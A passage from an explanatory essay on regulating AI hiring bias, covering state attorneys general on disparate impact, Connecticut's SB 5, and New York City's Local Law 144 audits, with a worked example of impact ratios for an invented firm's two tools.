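As federal agencies retreat, some states and cities are doing more. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states declared that disparate impact claims remain enforceable under both state and federal law (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). This may lead to conflict, because Executive Order 14281 directs the federal Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides such state rules.

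Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from defending against discrimination claims by saying that an AI made the decision. The rule holds employers responsible for these decisions, but it doesn't define which rejections are unfair.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, comes closer to prescribing a test. An employer may use an automated tool to hire or promote people only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit and given candidates ten business days' notice. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. A state audit in December 2025 found enforcement "ineffective", but Mills reports that the city began to investigate on its own initiative in January 2026 and has since issued its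 first real fines.

The New York audit calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit also does not have to separate applicants who could do the job from those who could not. If the invented firm recruited in New York, its published summary would show 0.72 for Tool A and 0.86 for Tool B. A job seeker comparing the two would probably prefer Tool B, even though it rejects 40 per cent of capable black applicants.
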